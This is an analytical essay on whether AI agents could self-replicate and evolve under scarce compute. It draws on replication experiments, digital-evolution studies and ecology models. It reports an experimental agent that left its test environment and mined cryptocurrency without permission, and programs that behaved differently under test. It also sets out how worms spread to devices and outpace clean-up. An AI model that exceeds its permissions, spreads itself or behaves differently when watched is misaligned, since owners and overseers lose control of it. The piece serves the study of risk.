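In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic asked whether agents could spread without data-centre chips, using cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (weights) got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a reply of 1,300 tokens, or roughly a thousand words, would take almost an hour.

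The copying test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Zhou and Freeman say that stronger models can also complete the sequence, and that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them.

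Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their historical rate, with small replicators possible soon after. They expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days. The date is a rough extrapolation from an index of general AI ability, which may not track the ability to replicate, so it could be too early or too late. Guan and colleagues found that a good harness made up for many weaknesses of a model small enough for one GPU, so better software might bring the date forward even if models improved more slowly.

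Critics objected that the experiment did not show what the headline suggested. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the software executive Gregory Kurtzer wrote that it involved no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the set-up was engineered to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo made similar complaints. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

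Kurtzer makes a good case about the copying test. The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, which Zhou and Freeman acknowledge makes their result an upper bound. GLM-5.2 was far too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed eight copies of a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. None of those copies had shown that it could do the same. As Tom's Hardware notes, models small enough to fit on the devices still can't reliably complete the sequence.

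The objection doesn't apply to self-replication in general, because Guan and colleagues' agent broke into machines and ran copies of its own model on the ones with GPUs. The critics have shown only that nobody has yet done this with a small model on household hardware.

In all these experiments, people gave the agents copying tasks, so the results are weak evidence of whether an agent would spread unprompted. Some evidence suggests that agents may take compute for purposes nobody gave them. According to Live Science, an experimental agent in a December 2025 study by researchers linked to Alibaba left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. A criminal could also instruct an agent to spread, and its copies would carry the same instruction.

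### What a copy inherits

Copying a weights file reproduces it exactly, so the copy keeps the values that developers trained into the model. Any differences between an agent and its copy have to come from the agent's notes, instructions and code.

Zhou and Freeman's study is the best evidence that useful differences can be passed down this way. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, instances of Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by earlier instances, and their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. The improvement came from the notes, which later instances could use without repeating the work that produced them. Biologists would call this Lamarckian inheritance, since the copies receive what their predecessors learned.

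Agents can also change their own code. Guan and colleagues' agent sometimes rewrote its code after a failed attempt, although they had not told it to improve itself or designed it to depend on doing so. The next copy inherits such a rewrite only if the agent installs the new version on the next machine. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, expects agents to routinely consider what changes might help them operate better and then deploy copies with those changes.

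Inheritance is much less reliable if the copy has to learn from its parent. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a November 2026 study, Arend Hintze trained a new model from random weights on text that its parent had generated. The parent, Qwen3-0.6B, is among the smallest pre-trained language models. After two billion tokens and about two days on a data-centre GPU, the child could reproduce the program for making further copies almost perfectly. But on tests of knowledge and skill, its margin above chance was only about a third of its parent's. It lost most on text unlike what the parent wrote unprompted. An agent that spread in this way could pass on its ability to replicate while losing much of its other knowledge and skill.

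Hintze also found that variation can disappear. In one experiment, tiny models copied their own weights and made small random changes to each copy. Most changes that had any effect broke the copying program. In 12 of the 100 populations with the highest mutation rate, a random change disabled the line of code that made the changes. The resulting variant took over because none of its offspring were defective, and from then on the population could not evolve. Present agents already copy their weights exactly, and a lineage that starts out mutating its weights may end up doing the same, though it could still change through its notes and code.

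### Learning and selection

The rise from 45% to 84% is an example of learning, though it resembles evolution. Later instances did better because they had better notes. Selection would have required agents with certain sets of notes to make more copies of themselves, so that those notes spread at the expense of others. In the Price equation, a gain that comes from each generation improving on the last belongs to the transmission term.

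In a made-up example of the selection term, half the agents in a population carry poor notes and succeed in 45% of attempts, while half carry good notes and succeed in 84%, so the average success rate is 64.5%. Each success produces one new agent with the same notes, and the new agents replace the old. About 65% of the population now has good notes, and the average success rate is 70.4%. The average rose because the agents with good notes left more copies, even though no agent learned anything.

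Learning can create the differences that selection acts on. If success at the task translated directly into copies, the lineage with good notes would gain on the one with poor notes by a factor of 1.87 every cycle. Starting from 1% of a full pool, it would hold more than half after eight cycles. By comparison, Lineage A, with its 10% overhead, took about 44 cycles to fall to half. Know-how could therefore decide which lineages survive long before a modest overhead from good behaviour had much effect. An agent with excellent notes might win whether its values were good or bad.

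Notes might also affect conduct directly. The copies in Zhou and Freeman's test inherited skill, and copying the weights exactly would have preserved their trained values. But a predecessor could write that a certain rule is safe to ignore, and a copy with identical weights might follow that advice. An experimenter could check for this by measuring how often later generations follow a rule, as well as how often they succeed.

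### Variants competing for the same compute

In one test in Hintze's study, variants competed for a limited supply and some displaced others. The competitors were very small language models, with about 27,000 parameters at the start. Each model carried a text that served as its genome. Running this text as a program trained a new model to repeat the text, and errors in the repetition were the mutations.

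The population held 100 models, and in every generation each received the same budget of 40 trillion computing operations. Training used part of this budget, and each offspring used another trillion operations. The software then pooled all the offspring and drew the next 100 models at random, without scoring any models. A model did well if it had enough operations left to produce many offspring and if enough of them worked.

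The ancestor was deliberately made bad at copying itself. It had enough compute for 24 offspring, but only about 5.5% were exact copies. Early in the run, a mutation made the model slightly wider, which increased the compute needed for training and cut the number of offspring to 21, but 12 of the first carrier's 21 offspring were exact copies. A second mutation sped up learning, and 21 of its first carrier's 25 offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations, 88 of the 100 models worked, and all 88 descended from the same two mutants. The average share of exact copies had reached 92%.

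In an earlier run, Hintze let models reproduce in proportion to their speed alone. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parental places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out one generation later.

These experiments show that language models can meet all of Lewontin's conditions at once, but not that today's agents do. The models had no tools or goals, and Hintze had built in places where mutations would do no harm, because random changes to ordinary program code are nearly always fatal. He thinks lineages of large language models competing for compute and energy are still far off.

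The tests on capable agents did not include competition of this kind. Palisade measured whether an agent could reach the next machine, with no rival trying to take the same one. Each copy of Guan and colleagues' agents reserved a target before attacking it and shared what it found with the rest. This coordination makes the worm more effective, but it removes the rivalry that would show which variants spread best. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* comes a little closer to scarcity with a test in which an automated process keeps shutting down services to reclaim their resources. The test measures whether an agent copies itself under that threat, but it includes no second variant that could gain from the agent's losses.

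### How much compute uncontrolled agents could hold

Household devices are numerous, but each has little computing power. As Tom's Hardware reports, Zhou and Freeman considered a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) the size of Kimwolf, which infected more than two million devices at its peak. If each instance of the model ran across 15 devices, the botnet could run about 133,000 instances, but their combined output would match only about 40 H100s, data-centre GPUs of an earlier generation. The estimate assumes the speed Anthropic measured on a fast local network, so devices scattered across the internet would do worse. However, a real replicator could also find better hardware than television boxes.

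Renting chips would be far easier. Hintze gives a price of $100 to $200 for two days on an H200, which is more powerful than an H100, so 40 H200s would cost between $2,000 and $4,000 a day. An agent that could earn or steal that much would have little reason to take over two million ovens and television boxes, unless its main aim was to be hard to shut down.

Stolen data-centre chips could support a much larger population of agents. Guan and colleagues ran their worm on two types of GPU from classes that have shipped in the millions. Stealing 0.1% of a million GPUs would yield 1,000, with far more computing power than the imagined botnet. However, companies have more reason to watch their hardware, and are more likely to notice the loss of an expensive server than a family is to notice a slow television box.

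How much of this compute agents could keep depends on whether they copy themselves faster than people remove them. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports that for Mirai, an earlier botnet, internet providers that quarantined infected homes and notified customers cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, compared with 74% without notification. Anthropic estimates that setting up a model on its television boxes would take 28 to 51 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours for the 26-billion-parameter one. The table combines these figures, assuming that every instance makes one copy in that time, no attempt fails and there are always more vulnerable devices.

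| Hours to set up one copy | Instances after 14 days, per starting instance, with no clean-up | With 74% cleared | With 92% cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 4,096 | 1,065 | 328 |
| 51 | 96 | 25 | 8 |
| 71 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 150 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

On these assumptions, the faster clean-up would stop only the slowest replicator. But the assumptions strongly favour the AI. Current small models often fail, and a model spread over 15 boxes stops working if it loses one and can't replace it. At the faster clean-up rate, it would lose one about every nine hours, long before the 26-billion-parameter model had finished its first copy. Sending files of many gigabytes between homes would also make the infection easier to spot than Mirai was. However, Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that surviving copies take over the work of lost ones and can reinfect cleaned machines.

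A population of agents on household devices would have little compute even if it grew very large. One on data-centre chips could have a great deal, but owners would notice it more easily. Neither exists yet, as far as Zhou and Freeman know. They wrote in October 2026 that agents were getting better at the individual steps of replication, but that there was no full rogue replicator.

### What would settle the question

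The missing experiment would give capable agents the same conditions as Hintze's tiny models: heritable differences, a fixed supply of compute, and nobody choosing the winners. Researchers could start two lineages in equal numbers on a sealed network, with the same weights but different instructions. For example, one lineage might be told to respect a limit on how much compute it takes. Each lineage would be free to fill any machine the other lost. If one consistently increased its share of the machines over many generations, and its copies kept the instruction that distinguished it, that would be selection among AI agents.

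The experiment would need control runs. In some, the agents should not be able to add to their notes, so that learning is not mistaken for selection. In others, the two lineages should differ only in name, to show how far one can get ahead by luck.

The test would also have to be bigger than those so far. Guan and colleagues' worm held about 20 machines after a week and reached at most seven generations. If two lineages started at equal size and one had a 10% handicap in every generation, its share would fall from half the population to about a third after seven generations. With 20 machines, it would hold six or seven instead of ten, which could easily happen by chance in a single run. A few hundred machines and several dozen generations would give a much clearer answer.

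Strong evidence that AI agents were evolving outside the laboratory would be an altered version replacing the one it came from, in a group that nobody is directing. Investigators would have to recover enough copies to work out their family tree, then show that the change had helped the newer version spread. A large outbreak of identical copies would be dangerous but would not be evidence of evolution.

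## Which lineages persist when compute is scarce

When compute is scarce, a lineage of agents that copies itself quickly can still lose to a slower one on the same network. Copying speed is the number of copies an instance makes in a given time when it has all the compute it can use. Replication efficiency is the number of working copies a lineage makes and sustains per unit of compute. An agent that copies itself every minute is inefficient if most of the copies fail, or if each needs a whole rack of chips to run. This inefficiency does little harm to the lineage while machines are idle, but it can determine which lineage persists once all the machines are in use.

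### The lineage that can live on least

The ecologist David Tilman formulated a rule for this kind of competition. When several species compete for one limiting resource, the species that can survive at the lowest level of that resource wins. Ecologists call the lowest level at which a species can survive its R*. A population grows while the resource is above its R*, and this growth uses up the resource. The species with the lowest R* keeps growing after the others have stopped, which reduces the resource until the others die out. Many experiments with plankton have had this result.

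A standard formula for growth on a limited resource is

growth per cycle = μR/(K + R) − d

For agents, R is the compute free for an instance to use, and d is the share of instances that fail or that people shut down in each cycle. Before these losses, the growth rate is μ when compute is unlimited and μ/2 when R = K. R* is the value of R at which net growth is zero, which is dK/(μ − d).

Suppose a fast lineage has μ = 1 and K = 10, a thrifty lineage has μ = 0.5 and K = 2, and each loses a fifth of its instances per cycle. The fast lineage needs 2.5 units of free compute to persist, and the thrifty one needs about 1.33.

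| Free compute (R) | Growth of the fast lineage | Growth of the thrifty lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 29% |
| 20 | 47% | 25% |
| 6 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 8% |
| 1.33 | −8% | 0 |

The fast lineage outgrows the thrifty one while more than six units of compute are free. It stops growing when free compute falls to 2.5 units, but the thrifty lineage keeps adding instances and uses up more of it. Free compute settles at 1.33 units. At that level the fast lineage halves about every eight cycles, so the thrifty lineage persists despite growing more slowly at first.

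The result depends on how long instances last. If both lineages lost 40% of their instances per cycle, the fast lineage would need 6.7 units and the thrifty one 8, so the fast lineage would win. If both lost half, the thrifty lineage could not persist on any amount of compute. Frequent shutdowns favour fast copying because they keep machines free.

alexwasburne, a Substack author with a doctorate in theoretical biology, applies Tilman's rule to the market for AI tools, where the limiting resource is customers. The prediction is that small, specialised models will do well, because they can perform narrow tasks with less compute. That seems right for tasks that small models do well enough. But a customer with a problem that only a large model can solve is no use to a small model, however little compute it needs.

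### How separate niches let both survive

Two species competing for two resources can coexist only if each has the lower R* on one of them. Two kinds of phytoplankton may share a lake, for example, if one is limited more by nitrogen and the other by phosphorus.

Different hardware could let competing lineages of agents coexist. Suppose the fast lineage needs only 1 unit of free compute on data-centre chips but 2.5 on household devices, while the thrifty lineage needs 1.33 on both. The fast lineage then wins in the data centres and the thrifty one wins on household devices, so both survive.

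Customers can also create a niche. If hospitals pay only for agents that keep patients' records confidential, an agent that doesn't will earn nothing from them. A confidential agent could then persist there even if it would be outcompeted everywhere else. But an agent that faked confidentiality or broke into the hospitals' servers could still displace it.

Niches also form only if something prevents one agent from being the best at everything. *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* models microbes with a modified form of the growth formula above, in which being able to use many resources well reduces fitness. This penalty on generalists allows several specialised types to coexist. The penalty may be weaker for software, since an agent can store both a large model and a small one and run whichever fits the machine.

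### Shedding what copying does not need

The best-known case of selection for efficient copying is an experiment from the 1960s, in which Sol Spiegelman's group put the RNA of a virus called Qβ into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it. *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* describes how the researchers moved a sample into a fresh tube, let the copying continue, and repeated this 15 times, until almost none of the original RNA was left.

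In experiments of this kind, one RNA molecule gradually shrank from 3,300 nucleotides (the units of RNA) to 470. It lost the code for the virus's protein coat, along with everything else it didn't need in the tube, and kept just enough to bind the enzyme and be copied. According to *In Vitro and Ex Vivo Selection Procedures*, the enzyme also produced the shorter molecules faster.

The viral RNA in Spiegelman's experiment had no use for a coat only because his group supplied the enzyme and carried the RNA to its next tube. Outside the laboratory, the virus needs its coat to get from one cell to another. Some agents might lose their instilled values as the RNA lost its coat. The closest parallel is an agent on stolen compute, which has no customers to keep and no developer to satisfy. An agent that has to earn its compute may need its good conduct, just as the virus needs its coat outside the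 laboratory.

The biologist Thomas Ray built a digital version of this contest, called Tierra. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes it as using processor time for energy and memory for living space. Tierra began with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, which could only copy itself, in a memory that held about 60,000 instructions. The system introduced random errors into the copies. Once the memory was 80% full, with about 375 programs, it began deleting programs, usually starting with the oldest and the most faulty.

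Shorter programs appeared within a few million executed instructions. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray traces one of them to a single changed bit, which made a program measure its own length as 45 instructions. That program's offspring lacked the copying code and survived as parasites by running the copying code in their neighbours' memory.

Programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to parasites, but parasites of 51 instructions got past it. Other programs took the parasites' processor time and drove them extinct. Their descendants shrank to 61 instructions and could copy themselves only when they were next to similar programs. Cheats of 27 instructions then exploited this cooperation.

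The 45-instruction parasite lacked the code needed for replication, so it couldn't replicate on its own. What a lineage can lose and still replicate therefore depends on its neighbours. In the worm that Guan and colleagues tested, copies on machines without a GPU similarly relied on copies on machines with one.

In Tierra, the way the system shared out scarce processor time affected whether programs became shorter or longer. Equal shares favoured short programs, which need fewer instructions to make a copy. Shares that grew faster than a program's length favoured long programs, and one such run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. When shares were proportional to length, populations stayed at around 80 instructions for long periods and then jumped to between 400 and 800.

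Programs could also become longer and more efficient at the same time. At the end of one run, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one. The extra code reduced the number of passes, so the program spent less time counting and jumping back to the start of the loop. In a few hours, evolution made the copying process up to 5.75 times as efficient.

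Nobody paid Tierra's programs for doing anything useful, so Ray's results can't settle whether useful work would survive.

### Work that earns processor time

Avida, a later system, added that missing element. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports experiments in which programs received extra processor time for performing logical operations on pairs of numbers. The simplest operations doubled a program's processor time. The hardest, EQU, which marks the positions where two binary strings match, multiplied it by 32. Each population had room for 3,600 programs, so each new program replaced an existing one.

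Fitness in Avida is the product of two numbers:

fitness = replication efficiency × rewards for work

Replication efficiency here is the program's length divided by the processor time it uses to reproduce. A mutation that halved this efficiency but added EQU would still make the program reproduce 16 times as fast.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations over roughly 16,000 generations. The mutation that completed it made copying less efficient in 13 of the 23, and in 20 it would have been harmful overall without the reward. In the population that Lenski and colleagues followed most closely, losing any one of 35 of the program's 60 instructions would at first have destroyed EQU. It still lasted to the end of the experiment, because programs that lost it reproduced much more slowly.

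So programs under strong selection for replication can keep an ability for thousands of generations, even if it is fragile and takes a lot of compute, as long as it is rewarded. But the reward in Avida was large, and the system checked the work perfectly. An EQU answer with one wrong digit out of 32 got no reward. Buyers of AI services can't check honesty or restraint that well, and in Lo and Zhao's model, inaccurate rewards quickly stop favouring good conduct.

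Another 50 populations were rewarded for EQU but not for the simpler operations, and none of them evolved EQU. Developers train values into a model directly, so these values don't have to evolve from nothing. But a lineage that had lost a complex value would be unlikely to recover it by chance.

In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015) examine what happens to abilities that are no longer rewarded. They started with programs that could already perform several operations, including EQU. An operation called OR survived in all ten populations that evolved from one such program with a reward for EQU alone, while no other unrewarded operation was present in more than one. OR survived because every instruction it needed was also necessary for EQU, so a program could not lose OR by a single deletion without also losing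 the reward for EQU.

Being linked to a rewarded operation usually protected an unwanted one only temporarily. When Ostrowski and colleagues took processor time away from programs that performed the unwanted operation, most linked pairs separated, and the programs kept only the rewarded operation. In some populations, the operation AND persisted despite the penalty because it was linked to EQU, but the populations that separated the two went on to perform EQU best.

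Programs in this version of Avida gained nothing by being shorter, because their basic supply of processor time rose with their length. An unused ability can disappear even if losing it saves nothing, because copies with random damage to that ability do just as well, so the damage builds up.

Biologists have debated whether organisms lose unused functions more because dropping them frees up energy or because damage to them accumulates. In an experiment that Scientific American describes, 12 strains of *E. coli* lived on glucose alone for 20,000 generations and lost their ability to use other sugars. The researchers concluded that freeing up energy explained the loss, but later measurements pointed more towards accumulated damage.

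When compute is scarce, any of an AI agent's values that use compute are at risk. Its other values are at risk only if something damages them. Repeated fine-tuning for other purposes might do so, but exact copying of the weights does not.

### Fast copying that breaks easily

A lineage also wastes compute when its copies don't work. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (2001), by Claus Wilke and colleagues, shows that faulty copies can reverse the outcome of a contest between lineages. Wilke and colleagues evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the winner at the low mutation rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart.

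Wilke's team then made these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the fast copier won at low rates and the slow one won at high rates. Mutations did less harm to the slow programs, so more of their offspring worked. Caltech quotes Wilke as saying that organisms can trade replication speed for robustness.

The "flattest" refers to a map on which height represents fitness and nearby points represent similar designs. A fast but fragile program sits on a tall, narrow peak, and most small changes drop its offspring off the side. A robust program sits on a low, broad hill. Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth of a population on such a peak:

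growth = f × [2 / (2 + v + √(v² + 4v))]^(n/2)

Here f is the height of the peak, n is the number of traits that can vary, and v is the square of the typical size of a mutation divided by the peak's width.

Suppose ten traits can vary, and the fast copier's peak is 1.5 times as high as the robust copier's but half as wide. If mutations are a tenth as large as the narrow peak is wide, the fast copier wins, with growth of 0.91 against 0.78. Doubling the size of the mutations reduces the fast copier's growth to 0.55 and the robust copier's to 0.61, so the robust copier wins.

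Harris warns against applying this formula to AIs that design their own successors, because it assumes small random changes that are equally likely in either direction. In Harris's own model, long-run success depends on how well a program's descendants do. In an extreme case, the fastest copier in Hintze's population produced offspring that couldn't replicate.

Random mutation poses little risk to agents that copy their weights exactly, but these agents also rewrite their code and move to unfamiliar machines. Scarcity would then favour software that still works after a bad edit or on an operating system it was not written for, even if it is a little slower.

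### Copying and problem-solving from random programs

Tierra and Avida both started with a program that could already copy itself. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, so copying had to arise by accident. In *Computational Life* (2024), self-replicating programs had also emerged from random code and taken over.

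In each round, the system joins pairs of programs end to end, runs the combined code, and splits the result in two. A program reproduces if its code happens to copy it over its partner. Before pairing, each program takes a short arithmetic test. A program that passes is certain to get a partner (unless the experimenters also penalize it for running time), and one that fails has a 30% chance. Passing gives a program more chances to copy itself, but its own code must still do the copying.

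The first successful replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions. They had no room for arithmetic, and the number of solved problems fell as they spread. Later, a replicator that needed only a few bytes took over, and the number of solved problems rose.

The compact replicators survived mutations better, so they eventually took over even without the test, but they did so sooner with it. When Cicala and colleagues removed the instruction that made this compact design possible, another compact replicator evolved. It took over when there was a test, but without one it had not fully done so after ten million rounds.

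Hendrycks treats efficient replication and useful service mainly as rivals for the same compute. In Cicala and colleagues' experiment, more efficient copying left programs room for useful work, which they did because it brought them more chances to copy. But copying and useful work still competed for space. When the researchers had the system do all the copying, programs could use their full 32 bytes for arithmetic and solved more of the hard problems.

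Cicala and colleagues also tried penalizing programs for their running time during the test. Programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, they evolved to run differently during the test than during reproduction, which was possible because one memory register was nearly always above zero in the test and always zero otherwise. These programs still gave correct answers, so they were saving running time rather than cheating. But the result shows that programs can evolve to respond to a test even when they are far too simple to understand it.

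Niches also affected which problems the population solved. Its 32 groups each had a different problem. Isolated groups solved only the simplest type. When 5% of pairings could cross between groups, solutions to easy problems spread and became starting points for harder ones. At 50%, the groups solved fewer of the hard problems than at 5%.

### Language-model agents under scarcity

All these experiments involved inheritance and selection, but their programs were tiny. Studies of language-model agents use more capable agents, but most leave out inheritance.

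*SOCK*, a benchmark by Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), measures how well models copy files, start processes, keep them running and install a copy on a neighbouring system. Eight models completed 26 of 40 attempts, and the main reported finding is that "efficiency dominates" replication.

That finding results partly from how SOCK calculates its score. It multiplies ratings for qualities such as speed and stealth, and penalises the use of processor time, memory and other resources. An agent that takes the baseline time for a task gets half the possible speed rating, and using up the budget for one resource halves its score again. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7.58 despite completing all five tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52.76 after completing two.

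A lineage that fails three tasks out of five would not necessarily leave more copies than one that completes them all slowly, so the SOCK score is a poor guide to which lineage would persist. SOCK also stops after one copy per task, so it measures how efficiently an agent performs the steps of replication but involves no inheritance or selection.

Several simulations make agents live on a limited supply:

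- In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents pay energy for every token they generate, and larger models pay more. They earn energy from jobs or receive it as donations, and they shut down when it runs out. This is the closest of the simulations to a shortage of compute, because thinking itself uses up the scarce resource. It studies how agents adapt their behaviour, without inherited differences between generations.
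- The agents in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) search a grid for food and die if they run out. Each runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gets no hints about strategy or cooperation. The food-shortage experiments again concern behaviour under pressure. A separate version of the simulation adds sexual selection.
- *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) also lets agents reproduce, for 150 units of energy, when moving costs 2 and standing still costs 1. Nobody tells them to survive. Despite the births and deaths, the study's question is how agents behave, not which inherited traits spread.

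Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* describes a longer simulation by the company Emergence, in which agents shared resources for weeks or months and some turned to crime. The researchers say the agents had time to "evolve" distinct personalities, but these changes happened within each agent's lifetime rather than through selection.

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of inheritance and selection, in a simulated band of hunter-gatherers. Each run started with eight language-model agents, two of each moral type. Universal agents help everyone, reciprocal agents help those who help others, kin-focused agents help only their family, and selfish agents help nobody. Offspring always inherit their parents' type. The table gives the number of runs in which each type survived to the end.

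| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Scarcity did not favour selfish agents here. They sometimes killed one another as competitors, while reciprocal agents shared food among themselves and excluded free-riders. With only four runs, the difference between three survivals and two means little. The fall in kin-focused survivals, from six of eight to none of four, is harder to attribute to chance. If scarcity made no difference, a difference at least that large would occur about 3% of the time.

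The kin result seems to count against Hendrycks's prediction that AIs would prosper by helping only their own copies. But these families were small and needed outsiders to hunt large animals. When food was plentiful, a family that grew big enough could support itself, and a lineage with thousands of copies might be able to do the same.

The design also made the moral types more durable than an agent's values might be. Prompts fixed each agent's type, a checking step kept its actions consistent with that type, and no mutation could change it. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested which fixed values spread, but not whether values would erode. Thinking also used no food, so a reciprocal agent could judge its neighbours at length.

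### When a value survives scarcity

Tilman's rule lets us compare what may happen to an instilled value. The table takes the thrifty lineage, whose μ is 0.5, and adds a value that lowers μ by 5%. As before, K is 2 and a fifth of the instances disappear each cycle.

| Variant of the thrifty lineage | μ | Free compute it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No value | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Value that earns nothing | 0.475 | 1.45 |
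| Value that earns back twice what it costs | 0.525 | 1.23 |
| Value and a linked capability both lost | 0.45 | 1.60 |

When compute is scarce, selection removes a value that uses even a little compute without helping replication. When compute is plentiful, a lineage with such a value grows by 27% per cycle, compared with 29% for a lineage without it. When compute is so scarce that the lineage without the value can only maintain its size, the lineage with it shrinks by 1% per cycle and halves in about 69 cycles.

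If acting on a value gains an agent more compute than it uses up, scarcity favours the variant with that value, and the variant without it dies out. Experiments in Avida strongly support this, but only for work that a computer can check.

A value tied to a needed capability survives as long as the two stay linked. In the table, the lineage that gains nothing from its value still beats the variant that lost both the value and the capability. But a variant that dropped only the value would need 1.33 units and beat them both. Ostrowski and colleagues found that such separations usually evolve when they are beneficial. Agents that can edit their own instructions and code might find them much faster than random mutation did.

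The missing experiment would charge agents for thinking, as in *The Energy Society*, include inheritance, as in Zhou and colleagues' simulation, and let agents alter the instructions they pass on. Suppose one lineage checks its facts before submitting work, which takes extra tokens. Checking would earn nothing in some runs and earn compute from customers in others. In a third set of runs, checking would also catch errors in the agent's installation scripts, so agents that didn't check would make fewer working copies.

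Researchers could run each lineage alone to measure how much free compute it needs to persist, then run the lineages together, with compute plentiful in some runs and scarce in others. Tilman's rule predicts that the lineage with the lower requirement will win when compute is scarce, even if it grew more slowly when compute was plentiful. If it lost, then probably the lineages had found separate niches, one was exploiting the other as Tierra's parasites did, or the agents had changed during the experiment.

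## How far biological and cultural evolution are a guide

The RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes and the programs in Tierra and Avida changed through copying errors. With AI agents, by contrast, people or AIs can design the changes, a copy can inherit what its parent learned, unrelated lineages can exchange parts, and a successor may have almost nothing in common with its predecessor. Each of these differences changes what to expect from competition for compute, and some of their effects oppose each other.

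### Design instead of random mutation

Most mutations that affect fitness reduce it. Harris therefore expects the transmission term in the Price equation to be negative in biology when the trait is fitness itself. Selection has to make up this loss before a population can improve. A competent designer can make the term positive. Agents could then get better at replicating with very little selection, or a developer could restore honesty in a whole generation at once. Design speeds up progress towards the designer's aim, so whether it protects instilled values depends on who the designer is and what they want.

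Designers can also jump straight to a program very different from the one they started with. Harris calculates that the number of programs that would fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of those programs would crash or loop forever, so random mutation can search them only by small steps from a program that already works.

Selection builds up a trait only if offspring resemble their parents, so large changes between generations weaken it. Suppose one cycle of competition would cut the average share of compute that agents spend on helping people from 10% to 9%. If successors keep only a quarter of their parents' difference from the average, the average falls only to 9.75%, and the designers' choices could easily have a larger effect than competition.

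The same jumps undermine one of Boudry and Friederich's reasons not to worry. They expect evolved deception to build up over many generations, giving developers time to notice it, but a single redesign could introduce it all at once. Selection would not have produced the deceptive design, but could then spread it.

### Inheriting what an agent has learned

In a published review of *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, Juergen Brosius argues that the key to Lamarckian evolution is a mechanism that directs changes, not just the inheritance of acquired traits. When life consisted of self-copying RNA, a molecule could pass on a change it had acquired, but almost certainly nothing steered those changes in a useful direction. An agent's notes can meet both conditions, because its copies receive them and the agent writes them to improve its results.

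Lo and Zhao worked out how much faster this makes adaptation. In their model, each instance takes one of two actions, and only one of the actions leaves any copies in each generation. The fastest-growing lineage has a mix of actions that matches the odds, taking each action as often as it succeeds, as in the earlier example of the task and the rule of conduct. The odds then change, so that an action that used to succeed in 40% of generations succeeds in 60%. One instance in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the right mix for the new odds, and the rest have the old one. The table gives the average number of generations the population takes to remove 99% of the resulting loss in growth.

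| Kind of evolution | What changes in each generation | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Only the lineages' shares of the population | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Agents also learn, closing 10% of the gap to the best mix, and pass this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Agents also try one new variant, which closes up to half of the gap | 6.2 |

Selection alone is slow mainly because the better lineage starts out rare. Each tenfold reduction in its starting share adds about 28 generations. The starting share hardly matters once agents can learn.

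Learning also changes which lineage persists. Under selection alone, the lineage with the right mix displaces the other. With the table's rate of learning, it grows from 1 in 10,000 to only about 1.5 in 10,000 before the old lineage catches up by changing its behaviour, which removes the newcomer's advantage. A lineage of aligned agents might therefore survive competition from a ruthless newcomer, but only by learning to behave the same way.

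Slow learning can be worse than none. If agents close only 1% of the gap in each generation, adaptation takes 223 generations. This is longer than selection alone would take, because the learners improve just enough to keep the better lineage from taking over.

The faster methods also depend on agents learning towards the right target, which here means the mix that leaves the most copies. If a faulty evaluation leads them to settle at 55% instead of 60%, the lineage with the right mix keeps an advantage of only about 0.5% per generation and needs roughly 1,800 generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half the population. Where good conduct reduces the number of copies an agent leaves, this slow correction would work against good conduct.

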